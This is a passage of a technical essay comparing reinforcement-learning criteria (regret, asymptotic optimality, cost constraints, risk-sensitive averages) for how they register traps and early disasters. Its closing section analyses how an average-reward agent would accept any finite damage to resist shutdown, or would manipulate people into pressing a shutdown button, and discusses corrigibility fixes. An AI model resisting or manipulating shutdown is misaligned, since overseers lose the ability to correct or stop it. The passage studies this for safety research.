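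The regret from entering a trap has no such limit. If the agent could have earned 1 per step outside the trap and earns 0 inside, its regret grows by 1 at every step after it enters. Even a 1% chance of entering the trap early on adds about $0.01\,T$ to the expected regret over $T$ steps.

Without outside information, no algorithm can avoid this. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the agent picks the first action with probability $q$, its expected regret is about $(1-q)T$ if the first action is the good one and $qT$ if it is the bad one. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more.

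Most theorists therefore assume the problem does not arise. Boone and Tuynman, for example, restrict their study to communicating MDPs because they think learners should not be punished for getting trapped. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) makes the same assumption for regret that grows only like $\log T$. When every reward is 0 or 1, it bounds the constant in front of the logarithm by an expression proportional to $D^3$.

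The assumption can be relaxed a little. *REGAL* (2012) covers weakly communicating MDPs by replacing the diameter with the span of the optimal bias. Fruit and colleagues show that not knowing this span in advance increases a learner's regret. If some states might be unreachable, the learner has to keep testing whether transitions it has never seen are possible, and no efficient algorithm can then achieve logarithmic regret. In their experiments, regret grew like $\sqrt{T}$ when the learner didn't know the span and like $\log T$ when it did.

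An MDP can be communicating even if the agent takes extremely long to get from one state to another. If the agent escapes from a trap with probability $10^{-12}$ per step, the diameter is at least $10^{12}$. With 10 states, 2 actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the UCRL2 regret bound exceeds $T$, the largest possible regret after $T$ steps, until $T$ is more than $10^{31}$. So the guarantee is useless for any realistic run, although the long-run average still converges to the optimum.

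### Agents that have to try everything

Some theorists instead compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study this criterion in general environments, where the next observation and reward can depend on the whole history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At step $t$, the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from then on:

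$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{\gamma_t\,\bar r_t + \gamma_{t+1}\,\bar r_{t+1} + \dots}{\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots}.$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the expected reward at step $k$, given the history so far. The weights $\gamma_k$ have a finite sum, and dividing by the sum of the remaining weights keeps the value between 0 and 1. With ordinary discounting, the value is $1-\gamma$ times the discounted sum of future rewards.

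Let $V_\nu^*$ be the highest value any policy can achieve from the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap $V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi$ tends to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to 0.

The theorem requires one assumption, called "No Heaven", that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not almost all the time.

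Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it could press a red button at infinitely many steps but presses it only nine times. A second environment could be identical until the tenth press, which brings a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. The agent never presses a tenth time, so it sees the same histories in both environments and behaves the same way. But in the second environment, pressing the button always has a value of 1. The agent's value stays below that by some margin, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

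The proof extends this argument to any computable plan of any fixed length, starting from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent is infinitely often in a situation where some plan of fixed length would bring about the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Since the agent tries this plan repeatedly, the probability that the event has not happened after $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the probability that the event happens within 10,000 tries is more than 99.99%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

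One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no recognizable opportunity left to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to destroy itself. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove that the event happens or stops being accessible at a positive share of steps.

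Much depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment. In a forum discussion of Cohen's post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that these include worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which people can safely ignore. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of that, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

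The objection weakens the conclusion that the agent must try everything infinitely often. If a designer knows that the environment is a finite MDP with fixed probabilities, pressing the button a limited number of times is enough to estimate its effect with any desired confidence. But if the button might lead to a trap, even the first press can be fatal, as in the choice between Heaven and Hell.

### Value from now on and average reward

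Asymptotic optimality depends on the normalized discounted value of rewards from the current step onward, while the average reward includes every reward since the beginning. Hutter (2006) proves in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that the two quantities have the same limit whenever both limits exist. Sometimes only one limit exists, as when rewards alternate between 1 and 0. The average then tends to 1/2, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted value keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47.

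In a trap with a reward of 0, the agent earns 0, and that is also the best it can still do. Asymptotic optimality compares these two quantities, while regret compares the agent's reward with what it could have earned from the start.

| Measure | One-time loss of 1,000,000 | Permanent fall into a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret | stays near 1,000,000 | grows in proportion to $T$ |
| Regret per step | tends to 0 | stays above 0 |
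| Gap in value from now on | 0 after the loss | 0 after the fall |

So both criteria ignore a finite loss, but only asymptotic optimality also ignores a fall into a trap. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a well-known flaw, because an agent that jumps into a trap is optimal from then on. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues also warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

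The criteria agree in environments where an agent can recover almost all the lost value by switching to the optimal policy, however late it switches. In these environments, under mild conditions on the discounting, an agent whose expected gap in value tends to 0 also has regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 0 and 1 and picks 0 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret is only 40 after a trillion steps. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is at least 0.1 below optimal at each of those steps, so the gap does not converge to 0.

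### Exploring less or asking for help

One response is to give up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs about all computable environments. It can stop exploring when exploring further would lower its expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can either collect a reward of 1/2 at every step or test an action that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, if that time ever comes. With their choice of initial beliefs and $\gamma = 0.9$, testing at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worthwhile. If a test at step 100 fails, the agent assigns probability 102/103 to the action never giving 1. Another test then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops testing.

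*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats AIXI's lack of asymptotic optimality as a problem that added exploration can alleviate, whereas Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's caution reasonable. Both views have some merit, because AIXI's behavior depends on its initial beliefs. If those beliefs are bad, it may never discover a much better policy, or it may walk into a trap. When a forum reader suggested simply using such an agent, Cohen replied that almost any policy is optimal under some initial beliefs, so the agent may still strike the wrong balance between learning and safety.

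Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that the probability of handing over control tends to 0 and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

In the experiment, Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden sources of reward and traps that gave −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

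This is a small test with a mentor that never makes a fatal mistake. The theorem does not guarantee Mentee's safety, because Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own and generalizes badly. The theorem compares Mentee with how the mentor would do from Mentee's current position, so a Mentee in a trap would also satisfy the guarantee.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a separate safety guarantee. Its agent believes that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it regularly receives high rewards, it believes that trying anything new could bring a large loss for little gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these random handovers still take up about 4% of the agent's time around the trillionth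 step.

The performance guarantee again compares the agent with its mentors from the agent's current position, but the safety theorem also covers the early steps. When acting on its own, the agent will not trigger any event with a sufficiently simple description until a mentor has. A larger $L$ makes the agent more cautious, but several terms in its performance bound grow with $L^2$.

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor from the same starting state, so a fall into a trap counts against the agent forever. They prove that both regret and the number of requests for help can grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$ in multichain MDPs, even with infinitely many states. The agent must be able to measure how similar two states are and apply what it learned in one to the other. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the regret bound grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants,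 the bound for $n = 2$ is $10^{10}$ after a trillion steps, which still allows many finite disasters.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead scores an agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances in each round. A single round with a chance of 0 makes the product 0, whatever happens later. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the paper's algorithm brings both its regret and its rate of asking for help toward 0.

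## Criteria that register an early disaster

A mentor can reduce the number of disasters while an agent learns, but the average reward criterion still ignores a finite early loss. To make such a loss count, a designer can limit the harm the agent may do, add up its rewards until the task ends, record the disaster in the state, or give bad runs extra weight.

### Limits on cost

In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost $d(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the agent maximizes reward using only policies that keep the cost within a limit. Suppose a collision costs 1 and every other step costs 0. How well the limit protects against collisions depends on how the designer combines costs across steps.

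Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, limit the long-run average cost:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(S_t,A_t)\right] = \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

Here $\nu(s,a)$ is the long-run share of steps at which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. This share is 0 for every transient state, so costs there don't affect the average, just as rewards there don't. A robot that has a million collisions and then none has an average cost of 0, which satisfies even a cost limit of 0.

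An average limit makes sense for a resource that the agent uses all the time. Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of a wireless sensor that should send as many packets as possible within an average power limit. A few wasteful hours at the start do little harm. However, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also lists safe deployment among the uses of average constraints, and there the limit only rules out recurring harm. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) notes that earlier methods for long-run constraints put no limit on visits to transient states, and adds such a limit.

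Measures of how well a learning agent keeps its costs within a limit can also hide early harm. Aggarwal and colleagues let costs range from −1 to 1, set the limit at 0, and define the violation after $T$ steps as the total cost, or 0 if the total is negative. A learner that incurs a cost of 1 at each of its first 1,000 steps and −1 at each of the next 1,000 has a violation of 0 after 2,000 steps. They prove that two of their algorithms achieve zero violation in this sense.

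*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls this kind of measure soft violation. Hard violation adds up only the amounts by which the agent exceeds the limit. If an agent alternates between 1 below the limit and 1 above it, its soft violation is always 0, but its hard violation grows by 1 every two episodes.

Discounting gives later costs less weight than early ones. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) warns that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on average cost. For example, if each collision has a cost of 1, an agent that is harmless for 1,000 steps and then collides at every step has an average cost of 1, but its discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ is only about 0.004.

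A limit on expected total cost counts every collision in full. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) add up the costs until the process reaches a terminal state. They assume an upper bound on how long this takes, and note that most training runs have a time limit. If the process never ends and costs are not discounted, harm that recurs at any steady rate has an infinite total, so any finite limit rules out even one collision per century.

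The expected total also does not show how harm is distributed across runs. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), the cost limit is 25 per episode. A policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100, four times the limit, in the other ten. It passes because its mean cost is 10. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a stricter constraint that requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1.

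Another criterion limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. This probability is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, because every run that enters one includes at least one visit. As Wachi and colleagues explain, some methods limit the expected number of visits instead, because it is easier to compute. But this can be far too strict. If a policy enters an unsafe state with probability 0.001 and then stays for 1,000 steps, the expected number of visits is 1.

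In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues work directly with the probability over a run of fixed length. At each update, their method estimates this probability from sample runs. It then changes the policy in the direction closest to the one that most improves reward, subject to a condition that keeps the policy within the limit. With high probability, any violation of the limit during training stays below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of sample runs. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation and used them on the real machines without retraining. The practical version of the method does not meet all the assumptions of the theory, so the guarantee does not strictly cover these robots.

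The effect of such a limit depends heavily on the length of the run. If a robot takes one step per second and has a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision at each step, the probability of any collision is about 0.0004% in an hour, 27% in ten years, and 100% in an infinite run. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) distinguishes two cases for an infinite run. If the safe region has a part that the system never leaves once inside, the probability of staying safe is the probability of reaching that part safely. Otherwise, it is 0. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) similarly proves that the probability of staying safe forever is positive if and only if there is a safe set that no random disturbance can push the system out of. Where no such set exists, every policy has the same probability of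 disaster, so the limit cannot favor a cautious one.

A limit on the probability also treats one collision and a thousand alike. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) instead requires the agent to be safe at every step. The paper adds up the amounts by which the cost exceeds a threshold, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another.

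To satisfy this constraint, the agent must avoid unsafe states and also some states that lead to them. A car going too fast to stop before a wall has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every action has a positive probability of leading to a state that is unsafe or potentially unsafe. They find these states by working backward from the end of the episode.

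The constraint rules out any positive probability of an accident, so no policy satisfies it if every action carries even a $10^{-12}$ chance of one. Xiong and colleagues therefore have to assume that a safe policy exists from the starting state. They also accept that an agent with no initial knowledge cannot avoid all violations. Their algorithm's total violation grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, but it stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors, if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed margin.

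A weaker rule from Wachi and colleagues' survey limits only the expected cost at each step. With a limit of 0.001, an agent may have a 0.001 chance of a collision at each of 1,000 steps, which makes at least one collision 63% likely.

| Behavior | Average cost | Expected total cost | Probability of any collision | Safe at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| One collision at the start | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
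| 1,000 collisions with probability 0.001, otherwise none | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | no |
| One collision every million steps | $10^{-6}$ | infinite | 1 | no |

A designer would likely limit the probability of a collision if the aim is to avoid any collision, and the total repair cost if minor collisions are expected.

### Total reward until the task ends

Rewards can be totaled in the same way as costs if the process eventually reaches an end state, where the reward is 0 forever. The usual condition for a finite total, given in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024), is that the expected number of visits to each other state is finite under every deterministic stationary policy. In the notation of the absorption formula, the total reward is then $(I-U)^{-1}r_\pi$, where $U$ holds the transition probabilities among these other states. Some deterministic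 stationary policy is optimal.

Suppose that after the choice between careful and reckless, the machine breaks down for good with probability $10^{-8}$ per step. It works for $10^8$ steps on average, or about three years at one step per second. Careful has an expected total of 100,000,000, and reckless has 99,000,000. Suppose reckless also earned an extra $10^{-9}$ per step, which was enough to make it the only Blackwell-optimal choice. Its total would rise by 0.1, so the agent would still choose careful.

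When the agent cannot influence the breakdowns, this is the same as discounting. When it can, the signs of the rewards matter. Su and colleagues note that the end state acts as a goal if all rewards are negative and as something to avoid if they are all positive. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step until it finishes a delivery, which takes 100 steps. It can also take a one-time penalty and end the task immediately by driving off a loading dock. Driving off the dock gives a higher total reward if the penalty is less than 100.

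*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that keeps the best policy from ending in an unsafe state. In its example, the best policy always ends in the unsafe state when the penalty is 1, and always ends in a safe one when the penalty is more than 2. The required penalty depends on the size of the MDP, so a penalty that works for a short delivery may be too small for a long one.

The total-reward criterion fails to register an early disaster if the agent can avoid termination forever while earning a positive average reward. Every policy that does so has an infinite total, with or without an early loss of 1,000,000.

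*Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) objects that even when the expected total reward is finite, a strategy that maximizes it may accept arbitrary risks for a minimal improvement. For example, an agent would accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing 999,999 in exchange for a sure reward of 1, because this raises its expected total by 0.000001.

### A flag in the state

A designer can keep the average reward criterion and add a flag to the state. The flag starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when a disaster happens. While it is 1, the agent's reward is lower by $c$ at each step.

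Let $q$ be the probability that a disaster ever happens, and $g$ the long-run average of the original rewards. The probability that the flag is 1 at step $t$ rises toward $q$ as $t$ grows, so the average charge tends to $cq$ and the new gain is

$$g_{\text{flag}} = g - c\,q.$$

With the flag, careful has a gain of 1 and reckless has a gain of $1-c$. As with a reward machine, the enlarged MDP is generally multichain.

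*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the flag as its only measure of performance. The agent receives 1 per step until its first violation and 0 per step from then on, even if it returns to a safe state. The gain is therefore the probability of staying safe forever.

A flag also lets a constraint on average cost register an early disaster. If each step with the flag at 1 incurs a cost of 1, the average cost equals the probability of disaster, $q$, so limiting the average cost limits that probability. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) similarly turns the problem of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states into a constrained average-reward problem in a multichain MDP.

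The charge $c$ determines how much the average reward must improve for the agent to accept a greater risk of disaster. With $c = 0.1$, the agent accepts an extra percentage point of risk for any improvement of more than 0.001. One way to choose $c$ is to divide the loss from the disaster by the number of steps the agent will run. A loss of 1,000,000 and a ten-year life at one step per second give a charge of about 0.003. A charge of 1 would treat the same disaster as more than 300 times as bad.

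The designer may not want to allow any exchange at all. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) asks, for penalties in general, when the solutions of a penalized problem also solve the problem in which failure is forbidden. For the flag, the answer follows from the formula. If some policy has no risk of disaster, let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the highest gain of any such policy. The charge then has to satisfy

$$c > \frac{g^\pi - g_{\text{safe}}}{q^\pi}$$

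for every deterministic stationary policy $\pi$ with a positive risk $q^\pi$, where $g^\pi$ is its gain before the charge. There are finitely many of these policies, so a finite charge is enough, but it may have to be very large. If a policy earns 0.01 more per step and has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, $c$ must exceed 10,000.

This calculation does not depend on the delay between a mistake and the disaster it causes, unlike the calculation for the discounted penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. The drawback is that a disaster in a thousand years lowers the gain as much as one today, even if the machine will last only ten years.

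A flag does not help distinguish between policies when they all lead to disaster eventually. Suppose a delivery robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing at each step if it drives slowly and a one-in-a-thousand chance if it drives fast. It will eventually crash either way, so the flag's per-step penalty lowers both gains by $c$. If the rewards include the damage from each crash, the gains still reflect how often crashes recur, with or without the flag.

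The flag also deters the agent only from the first disaster. After that, the agent incurs $c$ whatever it does, and another one-time loss of 1,000,000 has no effect on its gain. Replacing the flag with a counter, as in the reward machine for the petrol station, extends the deterrent to as many disasters as the counter can distinguish.

Learning with a flag works well for a one-time choice. If the agent chooses reckless with probability $q$, its gain is $1-cq$, so policy gradient methods steadily reduce $q$, whereas without the flag the gradient was 0. If the agent faces the choice repeatedly, the gradient can vanish again. Lee and Ryu show that the same states are transient under every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. When a disastrous action is always within reach, all states with the flag at 0 are transient, so every such policy eventually leads to disaster with probability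 $q = 1$, and the gradient is 0.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that learns optimal policies in multichain problems of this kind, but only in the limit of infinite time. No algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a bounded number of steps.

### Exponential weights for bad runs

A flag requires the designer to specify in advance what counts as a disaster. An alternative is to make the agent averse to risk in general. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace the standard method to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. Let $C_n$ be the total cost over the first $n$ steps and $\lambda > 0$ a risk coefficient. The certainty equivalent of $C_n$ is

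$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda C_n}\right],$$

which is the certain cost that the agent considers as bad as the random one. For small $\lambda$, it is close to the mean plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a 5% chance of a cost of 1,000 is as bad as a certain cost of about 82, although its expected value is 50. Dividing the certainty equivalent by $n$ and letting $n$ grow gives the risk-sensitive average cost.

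Suppose the agent starts in a state where it receives a reward of −1 per step. At each step it stays there with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves permanently to a state where the reward is 0. The expected total reward is −10, and the ordinary average reward is 0.

To find the risk-sensitive average, let $a = 0.9\,e^\lambda$. The agent leaves after exactly $k$ steps with probability $0.9^{k-1}\times 0.1$ and is still in the costly state after $n$ steps with probability $0.9^n$. Therefore, for $a \ne 1$,

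$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda C_n}\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\lambda k}\,0.9^{k-1}\,0.1 + e^{\lambda n}\,0.9^n = 0.1\,e^\lambda\,\frac{a^n-1}{a-1} + a^n.$$

If $a < 1$, this stays bounded as $n$ grows, so the average is 0. If $a > 1$, it grows in proportion to $a^n$, and the average is

$$\frac{\log a}{\lambda} = 1 + \frac{\log 0.9}{\lambda}.$$

The switch happens at $\lambda = -\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

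| Risk coefficient | Risk-sensitive average cost |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.98 |

Above the threshold, the weight $e^{\lambda n}$ on a stay of $n$ steps grows faster than the probability of such a stay shrinks. The rare runs still in the costly state therefore determine the average, even though a run eventually leaves that state with probability 1.

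The calculation is a special case of an example in *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost* (Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández, 2005). That example has another state, which costs 2 per step and has a lower probability of staying, 0.81. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the average starting from that state is about 1.58. So the average depends on the starting state, even though the free state is the only recurrent class. *Average Optimality for Risk-Sensitive Control with General State Space* (Jaskiewicz, 2007) attributes this dependence to a risk coefficient that is too large, and avoids it with a condition that makes the process reach good states fast enough.

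The usual optimality equation can then fail to have a solution. Let $g$ be the average cost from the costly state, $h_1$ the relative value of that state and $h_0$ that of the free state. The equation would require

$$e^{\lambda(g+h_1)} = e^\lambda\left(0.9\,e^{\lambda h_1} + 0.1\,e^{\lambda h_0}\right).$$

With $g = 1 + (\log 0.9)/\lambda$, the left side equals $0.9\,e^\lambda e^{\lambda h_1}$, which is the first term on the right. The second term is positive, so the two sides cannot be equal.

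A large one-time loss still doesn't affect the risk-sensitive average. If an early phase adds at most $B$ to the total cost in every run, it multiplies $e^{\lambda C_n}$ by at most $e^{\lambda B}$. The certainty equivalent then rises by at most $B$, and this increase divided by $n$ goes to zero. The careful and reckless policies therefore remain tied for every $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a stay in the costly state, which costs 10 on average, raises the risk-sensitive average from 0 to 0.79, but a certain loss of 1,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The criterion registers early costs that have no upper limit if the probability of a long stay falls slowly enough.

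Su and colleagues criticize the exponential criterion for depending on the scale of the rewards. If the designer measured the same cost in cents instead of dollars, the threshold for $\lambda$ would fall from 0.105 to 0.00105.

The criterion also ignores differences in the probability of a permanent disaster. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández prove that, when every stationary policy reaches a certain state within a bounded expected time, the best average $J^*$ satisfies

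$$J^*(s) = \min_a \max\{J^*(s') : p(s'|s,a) > 0\}.$$

The ordinary gain weights the possible next states by their probabilities, but here only the worst one matters. The two routes past a permanent trap show the same effect. If each step in the trap costs 1 and each step outside costs 0, the free route has

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda C_n}\right] = 0.98 + 0.02\,e^{\lambda n},$$

so its risk-sensitive average is 1. Halving the risk to 0.01 lowers the certainty equivalent by at most $(\log 2)/\lambda$, which is about 1.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$, however long the run is. This fixed difference disappears from the average. An agent that minimizes the ordinary average would pay any finite price for the safer route, while a risk-sensitive one is indifferent between the two.

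Su and colleagues apply the exponential criterion to the total cost instead of the average. A loss that is sure to occur counts in full, because adding a constant to the cost adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent. For the costly state, the expected total cost is 10, while the certainty equivalent is about 13 at $\lambda = 0.05$, about 30 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and infinite from $\lambda = 0.105$ on.

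Su and colleagues prefer a related measure, the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which does not depend on the units. For costs, EVaR is the smallest value, over all $\lambda$, of the certainty equivalent plus $\log(1/\alpha)/\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is a risk level the designer chooses. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it is about 55 for the costly state. They prove that some stationary policy is optimal for EVaR, provided that every policy eventually ends the task.

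They also warn against replacing a random end with a discount factor, as designers often do when they care only about expected values. In the example, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a total cost of exactly 10 for every $\lambda$, because the discounted cost is not random.

Discounting causes a further complication when the designer tries to approach the risk-sensitive average by moving the discount factor toward 1. Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that discounting gradually reduces the agent's risk aversion. After $n$ steps, the agent faces the same kind of problem with a risk coefficient of $\lambda\gamma^n$ instead of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient is only 0.18 after 100 steps. The best policy may therefore change over time, so the standard proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists,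 which compares finitely many stationary policies, no longer works.

In a modified result, Pitera and Stettner show that for each step $n$, once the discount factor is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted agent uses at step $n$ would minimize the risk-sensitive average if the agent used it at every step. In an example from *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024), the discounted agent follows one rule at first and later switches permanently to another. The switch comes later as the discount factor approaches 1.

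For simplicity, Pitera and Stettner assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in a single step, though they say weaker mixing conditions are enough. Under their assumption no state is transient, so the theorem does not cover losses that occur before a process settles.

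## Shutdown and the choice of an objective

Permanent shutdown is a trap if the agent receives a reward of 0 at every step afterward. An agent that maximizes its gain will then give up any finite amount of reward to make shutdown less likely, just as it gave up reward to take the safer of the two routes.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it works and 0 after it is switched off. At the start, its operators will switch it off permanently with probability 0.5. The agent can lower this probability to 0.4 by resisting, at a one-time loss of $K$. This loss includes all the damage that the reward function counts, such as a broken lock or a wrecked laboratory. By the absorption formula, the gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if the agent does not resist and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 if it does, whatever $K$ is.

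Over $T$ steps, the expected totals are $0.5\,T$ and $0.6\,T - K$, so resisting gives the higher total after $10K$ steps. At one step per second, that is about 116 days for $K = 10^6$ and about 317,000 years for $K = 10^{12}$, and the agent resists in both cases.

The result depends on whether resistance can succeed permanently. Suppose instead that the operators switch the agent off with probability $10^{-6}$ at each step, and that resisting lowers this to $10^{-7}$. Shutdown is certain in the long run either way, so both gains are 0 and the two choices are equally good under the average reward criterion. A bias-optimal agent still resists if $K$ is below about 9 million, because resisting raises the average number of steps it works from one million to ten million. If resisting removes the risk entirely, the gain rises from 0 to 1, and the agent again accepts any $K$.

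### Rewarding the agent for being off

A designer can remove the incentive to resist shutdown by giving the shutdown state a reward of 1 per step as well. This reward is used only to select the policy. In the original example, both policies then have a gain of 1, and resisting lowers the bias by $K$, so a bias-optimal agent does not resist. An algorithm that maximizes only the gain may still return either policy.

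However, the agent is indifferent to shutdown only if the shutdown reward is exactly 1 per step. If shutdown gives $c$ per step, resisting raises the gain by $0.1\,(1-c)$. At $c = 1 - 10^{-9}$, resisting gains only $10^{-10}$ per step, but the agent still accepts any finite loss $K$ to resist. Recovering a loss of 1,000,000 would take $10^{16}$ steps, or about 317 million years at one step per second. At $c = 1 + 10^{-9}$, the agent accepts any finite loss to make shutdown more likely.

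Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove a similar result in *Corrigibility* for an agent that acts, observes whether its operators press a shutdown button, and acts again. If the payoff for shutdown is too low, the agent accepts a loss to prevent the press. If the payoff is too high, the agent accepts a loss to cause the press, and if it cannot reach the button, it might even do harm so that people press it. They also note that the payoff only needs to be approximately right if manipulation brings the agent a large loss.

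The margin for error in $c$ disappears under average reward. An agent that maximizes its total reward over $N$ steps resists shutdown only if $0.1\,(1-c)N$ exceeds $K$. With $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $K = 1{,}000$, any $c$ above 0.99 stops it from resisting. If the agent could also raise the probability of shutdown by 0.1 at the same cost, $c$ would also have to be below 1.01 to keep it from doing so. The width of this safe range is proportional to $K/N$, so the range shrinks to the single point $c = 1$ as $N$ grows.

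The two rewards also have to stay equal. If the agent finds a way to earn 1.001 per step, it has a reason to resist again. Soares and colleagues examine a correction that adjusts automatically, so that a shutdown is always worth what the agent would have expected without one. It has two flaws:

- The agent will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that machines it builds also obey the shutdown command. *Human Control* (2023) uses a definition of shutdown that covers such subagents.
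- The agent can benefit from tying the button to bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so watching it is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction then makes a press worth 10 too, so building the arm is worth 10.

Other researchers propose making the agent prefer shutdown, which in the example means setting $c$ above 1. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests making shutdown the primary goal and useful work a secondary one, or promising shutdown as a reward for good work. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that the risk of such an agent manipulating people into switching it off is not so serious. This argument is harder to accept for an agent that maximizes average reward, since no finite loss would deter it from manipulating them.

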